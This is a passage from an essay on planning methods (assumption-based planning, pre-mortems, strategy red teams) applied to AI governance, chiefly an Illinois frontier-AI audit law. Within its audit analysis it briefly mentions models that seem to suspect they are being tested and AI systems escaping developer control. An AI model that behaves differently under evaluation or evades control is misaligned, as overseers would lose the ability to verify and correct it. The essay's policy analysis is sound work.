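# Assumption-based planning, pre-mortems and red teams applied to AI strategy goals

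## What is being tested, and where the three methods came from

Assumption-based planning, pre-mortems and strategy red teams are methods for finding a plan's weak points before anyone carries it out. All three originated outside AI, in armies, intelligence agencies and companies. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and norms that shape how companies and states build and use AI. Plans in this field also need this sort of checking, and many of them involve things nobody has tried.

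### AI strategy goals

An AI strategy goal is a nearer-term aim, such as a law, a treaty or an institution, that people pursue because they expect it to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. It is narrower than "reduce the risk of catastrophe" and broader than "brief this senator on Tuesday." Rethink Priorities, a think tank, called these "intermediate goals" in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* and compared them to developing a cheaper malaria vaccine in global health. In October and November 2022, it asked 229 people who knew the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals, and 107 replied. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, and a member of the survey team later conceded that the list had odd omissions as a result.

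Three examples will recur:

- Yearly audits: a law makes each large AI developer hire an outside auditor every year to check its safety practices.
- Chip export controls: a government stops a rival country from getting the most advanced AI chips.
- An international halt: governments agree to stop training AI systems beyond some level of capability.

Each of these is valuable only if it leads to a safer outcome through a chain of further events, and the problems are usually in that chain.

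Audits are one example. Illinois became the first American state to require them when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audit duty a year after that. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws on which Illinois modelled much of its act contain no such duty. For the audits to make anyone safer, the auditor has to see enough of what the company does and know what danger looks like. A bad finding then has to make the company change course before the harm occurs. An audit can follow the statute exactly and still achieve nothing if one of these conditions isn't met.

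The case for export controls rests on more assumptions than their supporters in government usually spell out. When the US Commerce Department issued a new chip rule in November 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it, saying it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Someone who wants the controls for the sake of AI safety must also assume that fewer chips will slow Chinese developers, that the slowdown will widen the American lead, and that American developers will use that lead for safety work instead of going faster. The last assumption is about how American companies will behave, and nothing in an export rule makes it true.

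A plan for an international halt relies on the assumptions that the governments that matter will sign, that they can detect a secret training run, that the halt will last long enough for researchers to learn how to make more capable systems safe, and that someone will be able to tell when that work is done.

### Why these goals are hard to test

AI strategy offers very few chances to test a plan the way an engineer can test a bridge, by loading it until it bends. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, describes the problem as a lack of base rates. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have turned out one way or the other, but there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count. Even the Illinois audits, the most ordinary of the three examples, will yield only about one round of results a year, starting in 2028.

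The results will also be hard to interpret. If no AI disaster happens in Illinois by 2030, supporters of the law will credit the audits, and critics will reply that there was never going to be a disaster. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) is about AI assistants rather than AI policy, but in both cases feedback comes late, it is mixed with the effects of other causes, and decisions are hard to reverse. Jain proposes judging such decisions beforehand by the premises that justify them, because the outcome will not settle whether they were good decisions. All three methods rest on much the same idea.

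Opponents also adapt. The November 2026 chip rule was introduced because Chinese firms could get around earlier controls by using advanced American chips remotely, in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence for chips that go to data centres supplying "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips might be diverted from there. Controls on where a chip goes assume, at least in part, that its location decides who benefits from it. That assumption failed, and a study of how well the old controls worked would describe an opponent that has since changed its methods.

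When evidence is missing, people usually rely on expert judgement, but here the experts disagree. Convergence Analysis has compiled the record. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different AI questions, rated the forecasts more favourably but also found such questions harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, and rewarded them for persuading one another. The specialists began with much higher estimates of the risk that AI would cause human extinction. After months of argument, with thousands of forecasts and millions of words, the two groups had not converged.

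This condition is called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system affect one another, how probable different values of the key variables are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Disputes about a halt involve all three. People disagree about whether a signed halt would stop dangerous research or drive it into secret laboratories, and about how likely China and the United States are to sign one. They also disagree about how many years of delayed medical progress a given cut in risk is worth, which no amount of data will resolve.

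Forecasting the future and then picking the best response works poorly under these conditions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways this approach can fail: gridlock, when the parties cannot agree on a forecast, and overconfidence, when they agree on one that turns out to be wrong. Mengesha also cites experimental games, modeled on climate negotiations, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players did not know where the threshold lay, or what crossing it would do, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. This is discouraging for a halt, since nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins.

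A plan can also backfire, meaning that pursuing the goal makes the problem it addresses worse. Mengesha mentions the regulator's standing fear of driving innovation offshore, and an audit law would backfire if it pushed a developer out of every auditor's reach. Export controls could backfire by giving China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. The attack on Pearl Harbor is a historical case. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recounts in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) that Japan meant the raid to break American morale and force a compromise in the Pacific. Before the attack, one Japanese planner objected that a war beginning further south might still end in compromise, whereas a raid on Pearl Harbor would destroy any hope of one, but the plan went ahead.

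### Three ways to attack a plan

One response to deep uncertainty is to list the possible futures and test the plan in each, but the list grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes an attempt by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 features of the future, such as how fast AI improves and which region leads. These features have 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The three methods instead start with the plan and look for whatever would make it fail, which a team can do without agreeing on any probabilities.

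RAND, a research institute, developed assumption-based planning in its work for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army's planning process, Army 21, looked up to 30 years ahead, largely by extending current trends into a likely future world. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argued that no single future is very likely in uncertain times, and that planners should start from what their plan takes for granted, which they can know today. They defined an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans, and called it important if its negation would force significant changes to them. Jain and others now call such assumptions "load-bearing". The method's five steps run from listing assumptions to preparing for their failure. RAND's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002)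 presented the method for use in business and engineering as well, and traced many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

The method improves an existing plan rather than producing a new one. Dewar and colleagues found it more useful on mature plans, because planners have not yet made the trade-offs that expose assumptions when a plan is tentative or has no resource limits. By that standard, the Illinois statute is a much better subject than a halt that has only been proposed. They also acknowledged that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works. Watching one plan unfold cannot prove it either, unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful, and counted it a success on that measure. The measure is weak, since planners can enjoy an exercise that tells them nothing new.

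The pre-mortem comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, introduced it to a wide audience in the *Harvard Business Review*, but McDermott (2023), who joined Klein's company as a new graduate, remembers him trying it on a project team some twenty years earlier. Klein argued that projects fail partly because people who know about a weakness keep quiet about it during planning. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team that the plan has already failed and asks them to explain what went wrong, instead of asking what might go wrong as in an ordinary critique. The method is based on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein took that idea from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. At one very large company, an executive explained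 the imaginary failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project by saying that interest had waned once the chief executive retired, which few people would volunteer in a normal planning meeting. A law can lose its force in the same way when its sponsor leaves office.

Strategy red teams have the longest history. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. RAND kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. After the Yom Kippur War took Israel by surprise in 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing views, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA created a "Red Cell". A US Army school at Fort Leavenworth later taught officers to challenge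 the assumptions in their own side's plans. By 2003 the Defense Science Board was using the term for teams that play an adversary, devil's advocates who criticise an organisation's assumptions and strategies, and outside advisers with independent judgement. This definition is loose, and the board's list of successes includes an example from the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy sent two advisers into another room to draft a rival letter to Khrushchev.

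The board's list of failures is more instructive. It includes the Japanese navy's four-day game of its plan for the battle of Midway, held in May 1942. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the admiral in charge set their rulings aside. Somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle. The answer was vague, and nobody followed it up. Many officers left the game unhappy with the plan but did not say so. Klein later designed the pre-mortem to get people to voice such doubts. The story comes from a postwar book by two Japanese officers, so hindsight may have sharpened it. Still, it shows how an organisation can hold an exercise of this kind and learn nothing from it. The board's chairman judged the Pentagon's own record with red teams "mixed at best".

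| Method | What it takes as input | What it asks | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption-based planning | A fairly mature plan, with the documents and people behind it | What must stay true for this plan to work, and what could make it false? | A list of load-bearing assumptions that could break, warning signs to watch for, and actions to take now |
| Pre-mortem | A plan and the team that has just heard it | The plan has failed. Why? | A pooled list of reasons for failure, which the leader uses to revise the plan |
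| Strategy red team | A plan and a group with licence to attack it | How would an opponent defeat this, or a well-informed critic take it apart? | Countermoves, weaknesses and sometimes an alternative plan |

### Two meanings of "red team"

At an AI company, "red-teaming" usually means model red-teaming, which is probing an AI model for harmful or unwanted behaviour. For instance, testers write prompts that might get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, and record the responses. Majumdar and colleagues note that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

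Majumdar and colleagues argue that the term "red-teaming" narrowed in meaning as it spread. On their account, it began as an exercise in critical thinking that could start before anyone had built anything, and could conclude that nothing should be built. AI companies mostly test products that already exist. Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming an AI system throughout its life, from conception to retirement, with early questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all and how an adversary might repurpose the system.

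They are right about current practice, but they oversimplify the history a little. By their own account, the US National Security Agency was using red teams to attack classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in 2003 the Defense Science Board counted such attacks as red-teaming, alongside the work of devil's advocates. Model red-teaming therefore descends from one branch of the older practice, while AI companies mostly did not adopt the branch that attacks plans.

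Even the broad version in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* mostly targets an AI system, whereas a strategy red team targets a law, a treaty or an institution. Mengesha uses the term in this older sense when proposing a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file what they intend to do in specified emergencies, so that others could red-team the governance arrangements before a crisis. A single plan can involve both kinds of red-teaming. For example, an audit law might rely on developers' model red-teaming to find dangerous behaviour. A strategy red team would ask what happens to the law if the model red-teamers miss something, or if the developer picks the most lenient auditor it can find.

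## Assumption-based planning, worked through on an AI audit law

A lenient auditor is an easy weakness to spot in an audit law. Assumption-based planning is a routine for finding the weaknesses that are harder to spot, and for deciding early what to do about them. Dewar and colleagues divided it into five steps:

1. Identify the important, or load-bearing, assumptions.
2. Work out which of them are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers.
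3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which the organisation takes now to control whether an assumption fails. Usually it wants the assumption to stay true, but sometimes it would gain from the failure and can help it along.
5. Define hedging actions, which the organisation also takes now, so that it is better prepared if the assumption fails anyway.

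Shaping and hedging are easy to mix up. Dewar and colleagues later explained the difference with the example of an unreliable car and a dinner date on Friday. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is hedging, because your own car is still as likely to break down but you could get to dinner anyway.

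The last three steps depend only on the first two, so planners can take them in any order, or stop early if they have learned enough. Hedging takes the most work, because planners have to imagine a world where the assumption has failed and plan again from there.

### The Army case

Dewar and colleagues developed the method on a draft US Army doctrine called AirLand Battle-Future, which looked about 15 years ahead. They collected the relevant documents up to September 1990, interviewed members of the team that had written them, and agreed with that team on a list of 23 assumptions. The team had written down 15 of these, and the other eight were implicit.

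Dewar and colleagues printed nine of the 23 as examples, and judged that only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably important. They counted an assumption as important only if its failure would change the plan significantly. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies fails this test, because although the Army spent a great deal preparing to do so, it would operate in much the same way if allies stayed away from some future war. An unwritten assumption was that American long-range weapons would work, and the doctrine would be in serious trouble if they didn't. Nine examples from one doctrine are too few for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, since planners have usually argued about the assumptions they wrote down.

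People don't notice some implicit assumptions and would rather not discuss others. For instance, the doctrine assumed that the United States would still have a separate Army in 15 years, an assumption that Army officers had little reason to question in print.

For the second step, the researchers needed ideas about what could change over 25 to 30 years, and they wanted something better than an extension of current trends. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. Sixteen experts had to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that no major nuclear war had happened. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did and how it fought. The questions showed which changes the experts thought plausible. For example, they asked whether the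 United States still acted as the world's policeman and whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons and propulsion.

Fourteen of the experts finished all three rounds. The researchers then matched the questions against the list of assumptions and identified four vulnerable assumptions. They admitted that they had no systematic procedure for this matching. Everyone they asked was working at RAND, though almost half were serving officers on assignment there.

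Participants in a three-day workshop then imagined a separate world for each failed assumption. In one, other countries had learned to defeat American long-range weapons. Signposts for that world were fairly easy to name, because a country usually demonstrates a new technology before its troops can use it. The main shaping action was to fund research into countermeasures and ways to defeat them. In another world, the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping and the US Army mostly did domestic work. The participants could not think of a single event that would clearly show this world was emerging. They also preferred it to their own, so they looked for shaping actions that would bring it about.

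Dewar and colleagues later reported that the finding about long-range weapons led to changes in the doctrine, which now dealt explicitly with keeping the American lead. The method found something the planners had missed and were willing to act on. But the case can't show that the method prevented a failure, because the lead held and the assumption never failed.

Dewar and colleagues illustrated a failed assumption with a story from Peter Schwartz's book about scenario planning at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners worried that a reforming Soviet Union might flood Europe with cheap gas. They listed people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief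 economic adviser. Shell had hedged by cutting the platform's cost and refusing to overpay for oil fields. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier. Stories like this are memorable, but companies that hedged against something that never happened get into books less often.

### Finding the assumptions in a text

Ideally, a plan would pair each action with the belief about the future that justifies it. Planners usually write down only the actions, so an analyst must reconstruct the beliefs. Dewar and colleagues advised starting with statements that express a choice. An army that stresses offensive operations is giving up something on defence, so it must believe something about the wars it will face, whereas a promise to produce the best soldiers gives up nothing and reveals no such belief. By this test, "audits every year" is worth examining because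 the legislators could have chosen every quarter or every new model, but a promise of "high safety standards" is not.

The 2002 book has a chapter of such techniques. One is to split a plan into assumptions and actions, then link each action back to an assumption. *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), an online summary of the book, explains why this is useful. Suppose a company plans an expensive factory, but no forecast in the plan calls for one. Managers seldom spend that much without a reason, so the plan probably rests on an unwritten belief, perhaps that spare capacity will scare off competitors. The summary also recommends searching a plan for the word "will", which planners use when they have stopped treating a forecast as uncertain, and for "must", which they use when they have stopped looking for alternatives.

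The word search works badly on a statute because nearly every sentence is a command and legislators seldom put their forecasts into the text. The forecasts are in the speeches, which is one reason Dewar and colleagues told analysts to read speeches, testimony and earlier studies as well as the plan. When Illinois passed its law, state senator Edly-Allen described it as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The word "before" depends on an assumption about speed, because the audits can help only if an auditor arrives after a danger becomes visible and before it does harm.

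Planners can also give the list to a colleague who hasn't seen it, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. People enjoy pointing out obvious omissions, and Dewar and colleagues found some of the most critical implicit assumptions this way.

### The Illinois law in five steps

The example below illustrates the method. Its events are plausible, which is all the method requires, but they are not forecasts or findings about the audit business. The planning horizon is the end of 2030, which allows for three years of audits.

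The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. From 2028, an auditor checks each year whether the company is complying with this part of the act. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the aim as independent verification instead of relying only on developers' own reports.

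That purpose depends on having enough qualified auditors, an assumption that recurs in published AI governance proposals. The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. It doesn't set up a body to license or count auditors. AI companies also want people with this safety expertise, and could plausibly hire most of them before 2028.

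The auditors also need real access. The act entitles them to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. But the company may make them read on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. A company could plausibly decide that documents are enough. The auditor would then have to rely on the company's own tests, and some models seem to suspect that they are being tested.

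Another assumption is that the auditor will be independent of the developer who pays for the audit. The act bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. These are good rules, and in Dewar's terms they are shaping actions that the legislators have already taken. But the developer still picks the auditor and decides whether to hire the same one next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if everyone follows the rules.

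The remaining assumption in this group is that a year is short compared with the pace at which models change. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its original data showed this figure doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow roughly tenfold between one yearly audit and the next.

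The exact figure is uncertain. In January 2026 METR acknowledged that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had also measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum analysis from early 2026, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

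Whether tenfold growth breaks the plan depends on what auditors check. They check compliance, and a company with good procedures in 2028 may well have the same ones in 2029. But procedures that suit one model may not suit a model that can handle tasks ten times as long, and no auditor has to look again until the following year. At that rate, time horizons would grow by about a fifth even in the 30 days that a company has to publish its audit report.

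A longer look turns up at least four more assumptions:

- The company's framework covers the dangers that matter. The company writes it, and the auditor checks whether the company follows it.
- A bad audit changes what the company does. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and the act gives the state no power to block a model because of what an auditor found.
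- The danger comes from companies above the thresholds for revenue and computing power.
- The law survives. Skadden describes it as part of a growing patchwork of state AI laws, and Congress could plausibly replace a patchwork. The act lets developers comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits. That clause would be no help against a federal law that simply overrode the states.

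Dewar and colleagues, drawing on business experience, thought that more than six imagined failures were unwieldy and that fewer than three suggested a lack of creativity. The table shows the rest of the method applied to the first four.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough qualified auditors exist | By July 2027, fewer than three firms with frontier-safety staff have offered to do the work | A foundation pays AI safety specialists to train with audit firms from early 2027 | The state drafts an amendment that would let it hire one shared audit team, at the developers' expense |
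| Auditors get real access | The first published audit reports show that auditors reviewed only documents | Before companies sign the first contracts, the Attorney General publishes guidance that auditors need to test models | The Attorney General hires AI specialists to handle reports from whistleblowers |
| Auditors are independent of the client | A developer replaces its auditor within a year of a critical report | The legislature has a state agency assign auditors to companies | The state signs a standby contract with a second team that could repeat a doubtful audit |
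| A year is short compared with model change | Between audits, a developer releases a model that its own framework puts in a higher risk tier | The legislature requires an audit every six months | The state agency hires analysts to read the summaries of internal risk assessments that developers must send it, normally every three months |

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, and those in the table vary in how well they meet that standard. Three years in which no auditor found anything wrong would be a poor signpost for independence, because the cause could be either captured auditors or well-behaved companies. A dismissed auditor is clearer evidence, though companies also change auditors for routine reasons. The signpost for access relies on the act's requirement that auditors report their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The company must publish that report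 but may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, so it has some control over whether anyone sees the signpost.

Someone also has to monitor the plan's assumptions. The state's emergency management agency is the natural choice, because from January 2029 it must report on the law every year and may recommend changes to it. But the first round of audits will be over by then.

To decide what can't wait, Dewar and colleagues asked how soon an assumption might fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. Planners can wait if the warning will come early enough for the response to work, or if there will be no warning but they can respond quickly after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now. The supply of auditors is urgent because a signpost in July 2027 leaves six months before the duty begins, which is too short to train an accountant as a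 specialist in frontier AI. The interval between audits can't wait either, since that assumption already appears doubtful given METR's figures. At the current pace, time horizons would grow about 3.2-fold between six-monthly audits, close to the growth between yearly audits under the older trend.

Guidance on access could build on AEF-1, a standard that covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions the standard, to which METR staff contributed.

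Hedges can interfere with shaping. Dewar and colleagues gave the example of someone facing a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away is a sensible hedge because it gives you a head start, but it may invite the attack. Similarly, if Illinois announces that a state team will step in whenever there are too few auditors, audit firms have less reason to train their own people, so the state might do better to draft that amendment quietly.

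All four hedges also depend on Illinois having money and people who understand frontier models, or who can at least pick others who do. This shared weakness is easy to miss when filling in the table row by row. The act lets the agency charge large developers for the cost of running the law, which may cover the money. That Illinois will have the people is a ninth assumption, which is in the plan only because of the hedges. Dewar and colleagues warned that planning introduces new assumptions in this way.

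### The odds that everything holds

After all five steps, the planners know what could go wrong and what they would do about it, but not how likely the plan is to work. This omission is deliberate. Dewar and colleagues wrote that a plan's chance of success "does not drive" the method. Planners judge whether a failure is plausible, and use probability mainly to shorten a list that has grown too long.

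They had a decent reason not to cut the list by probability. For decades the Army's plans assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. That assumption could have failed in several ways. For example, the allies might have asked the troops to leave, the American public might have wanted them home, or the Soviet threat might have disappeared. The last of these happened, though it would not have looked like the most likely beforehand, and a planner who had kept only the probable ones could easily have left it out.

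The drawback is that someone who could fund either an audit law or a campaign for export controls gets no help in choosing between them. A plan can also be a poor bet even when each of its assumptions is fairly safe. Suppose each of the eight assumptions behind the Illinois law has a 90% chance of holding until 2030, an invented figure that is probably too high for some of them. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

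If nobody knows how the eight assumptions depend on one another, the chance that all of them hold could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each assumption fails in ten of them. If no two assumptions fail in the same future, one fails in each of 80 futures, and all eight hold in the other 20. If all eight fail in the same ten futures, they all hold in the other 90. In general, for n assumptions that each hold with probability p, the chance that all hold is at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and at most p.

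Both kinds of dependence are plausible here. Very fast AI progress would make yearly audits stale, draw specialists into the AI companies and put the companies' frameworks out of date, all at once. For given odds on each assumption, a shared cause like this raises the chance that they all hold, but it also means that when one fails, others fail with it. Other assumptions make each other less likely. Stricter rules on independence reduce the number of auditors who qualify, so Illinois could have to choose between having plenty of auditors and having independent ones.

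Dewar and colleagues thought that working through every combination of failed assumptions would paralyse the planners, since M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, which is 255 for eight. They therefore set combinations aside, except those that clearly need special attention. That is a reasonable rule for a workshop, and the effects of very fast AI progress seem like an obvious candidate for the exception.

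A plan can survive the loss of a load-bearing assumption, so 0.43 is not the law's chance of success, either. If the auditors turn out to be useless, Illinois still has whistleblower protections and a rule that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Multiplying can also mislead. Splitting "auditors get real access" into three smaller assumptions at 90% each lowers the total, although nothing in the world has changed. It is safer to estimate how likely each assumption is given that the earlier ones have held.

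Hedges improve these odds considerably. If a hedge saves the plan in half the cases where its assumption fails, the probability that the assumption either holds or has a working backup is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Four assumptions hedged | 0.53 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All eight hedged | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

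The lowest possible figure changes the most, tripling when the planners hedge everything. That is a strong argument for hedging when nobody knows how the assumptions depend on one another, because hedging helps the plan most in the worst case.

The "independent" column is calculated as if the hedges were independent too, but the four in the Illinois example all rely on the state's expertise. If there is a 50% chance that the state has the right people, and all four hedges work when it does and none when it doesn't, the average barely changes, from 0.53 to 0.54. But if the state lacks those people, the law's figure drops back to 0.43.

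The same arithmetic shows a weakness in ranking by plausibility. Suppose one of the eight assumptions has only a 50% chance of holding, and the other seven have 90%. Without hedges, the chance that all eight hold is 0.24. Hedging the weak assumption raises it to 0.36, while hedging one of the others raises it to only 0.25. Both failures are plausible, so a planner who doesn't estimate probabilities can't tell which hedge to choose. Rough guesses are good enough, and they don't depart far from the method, since Dewar and colleagues ranked items by importance multiplied by probability when they had to shorten a list.

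### Running the plan through simulated futures

Some analysts think lists are the wrong tool for a problem with this many combinations and prefer exploratory modelling. An analyst writes a computer model of how the plan is supposed to work and sets a range for each uncertain quantity, without having to decide which values are likely. The computer runs the plan through thousands of combinations, and a search program then looks for what the failures have in common, such as few auditors together with fast progress. The analyst changes the plan and runs it again, hoping to find one that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best for any of them.

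A simple model of the Illinois law shows the appeal. Suppose a company starts a dangerous practice at a random time, and harm follows D months later unless someone stops it. An auditor visits once a year, notices the problem with probability d and, if so, gets the company to fix it with probability r. If D is at most 12, the chance that the law prevents the harm is (D/12) × d × r.

If D is three months and the other two figures are 0.7, the law prevents about 12% of such harms. Replacing the auditors with perfect ones raises that to about 18%, while keeping the ordinary auditors and sending them every six months raises it to nearly 25%. Even with perfect auditors and fully willing companies, yearly audits can't prevent half of these harms unless the dangerous practice goes on for at least six months before causing harm. In the model, the interval between audits limits what fixing the other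 three assumptions can achieve, although all four seem like separate problems of about the same size in the table of signposts and hedges.

But the model has assumptions of its own. One is that a visible lapse comes before the harm. A low value of d roughly covers a company that hides its lapse from the auditor. The model leaves out an AI system that picks up a dangerous ability halfway through training and uses it the same week, at a company following all its procedures, and ten thousand runs would not reveal the omission. The results also depend on the ranges chosen. If D is limited to between nine and twelve months, yearly audits will appear to work rather well.

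Scale makes this worse in one respect, because thousands of simulated futures look thorough even when they all contain the same mistake. If several think tanks build their strategies on one shared model, they will also share its blind spots, whereas separate teams with separate lists might have made different errors. Modellers can rightly answer that any critic can find their assumptions in the code, while a judgement made in a workshop may leave no record. However, few people who work on AI laws will read the code.

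Assumption-based planning and simulation compete less than they seem to. Dewar and colleagues accepted any method that produced plausible ideas about events that might break an assumption, including simulation, gaming and gut feeling. A modeller needs to know which quantities are uncertain before varying them, and a list of load-bearing assumptions is a good place to start. For the Illinois law, it would make sense to write the list first and then model the parts that involve time, such as the interval between audits and the speed at which AI models change. It is harder to model whether auditors will write a damning report about a client they want to keep, and the planners may learn more about that by asking some auditors.

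## How pre-mortems and strategy red teams are run

Auditors who go easy on a client may not admit it, especially with their boss in the room. Klein designed the pre-mortem to get people to speak up in situations like this. A strategy red team tries to avoid the problem by bringing in people who have no stake in the plan.

### The pre-mortem, step by step

Klein described a session that runs as follows:

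1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, so that everyone is explaining the failure of the same thing.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally keep to themselves.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager. They keep going round the room, without repeats, until the leader has recorded every reason.
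5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The second step matters most. If a leader asks what might go wrong, people can answer "not much", and anyone who answers at length may seem disloyal. Once the leader has declared that the plan failed, people can offer their doubts as helpful answers to the leader's question, without having to argue that the plan is bad. The team also doesn't spend the hour arguing about whether failure is likely. McDermott recalls that at her first pre-mortem she felt pressure to prove she belonged by saying something insightful. A newcomer can deal with that pressure in most meetings by agreeing with the boss, but in a pre-mortem people impress others by finding a good reason for the failure.

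Participants write down their answers before discussing them so that they influence one another less. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) warns that people defer to those with authority and, when unsure, look to others for guidance. If a senior engineer starts by blaming the budget, everyone may end up discussing the budget. The handbook's rule for open discussion is that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and senior people speak last.

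Klein has the project manager speak first, an apparent exception to that rule. The others have already finished their lists by then, so the manager can't change what they wrote. A manager who opens with a real weakness shows that it is safe to be frank, while one who opens with a trivial weakness suggests the opposite. Participants still have to read their reasons aloud under their own names, so a nervous person can leave one out. Collecting the lists unsigned might be better when the plan has powerful sponsors.

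One of Klein's examples concerned software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. The team used it, and the project succeeded. Klein chose his own examples, though, and none is of a session that missed the real problem.

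The last step is the weakest, because the project manager decides what to change and may have the most invested in the plan. The Ministry of Defence's version makes it harder for the manager to dismiss a concern as vague. The team defines what failure would look like, names two to six immediate causes, and works backwards from each by asking what led to it. The team stops when it reaches an action or decision in the plan, since the planners can change that. Klein's version gets people to say what they know, so it works well with the ministry's, which traces those concerns to something the planners can fix.

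### A disaster after a clean audit

Suppose that in 2027 the people who will carry out the Illinois audit law hold a pre-mortem. They include officials from the state's emergency management agency, an auditor, and a safety engineer from an AI company. The leader tells them that it is 2031, AI companies passed every audit, and a disaster followed. Their answers below are invented to illustrate the method.

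Some answers are politically awkward. An official writes that the agency's only AI specialist left to join a developer in 2029 and nobody replaced them. Another writes that the state was lenient with a company that was building a large data centre there. The auditor writes that the fee was low, so the firm sent its most junior staff.

The safety engineer writes that the clean audits made things worse. The group traces this backwards:

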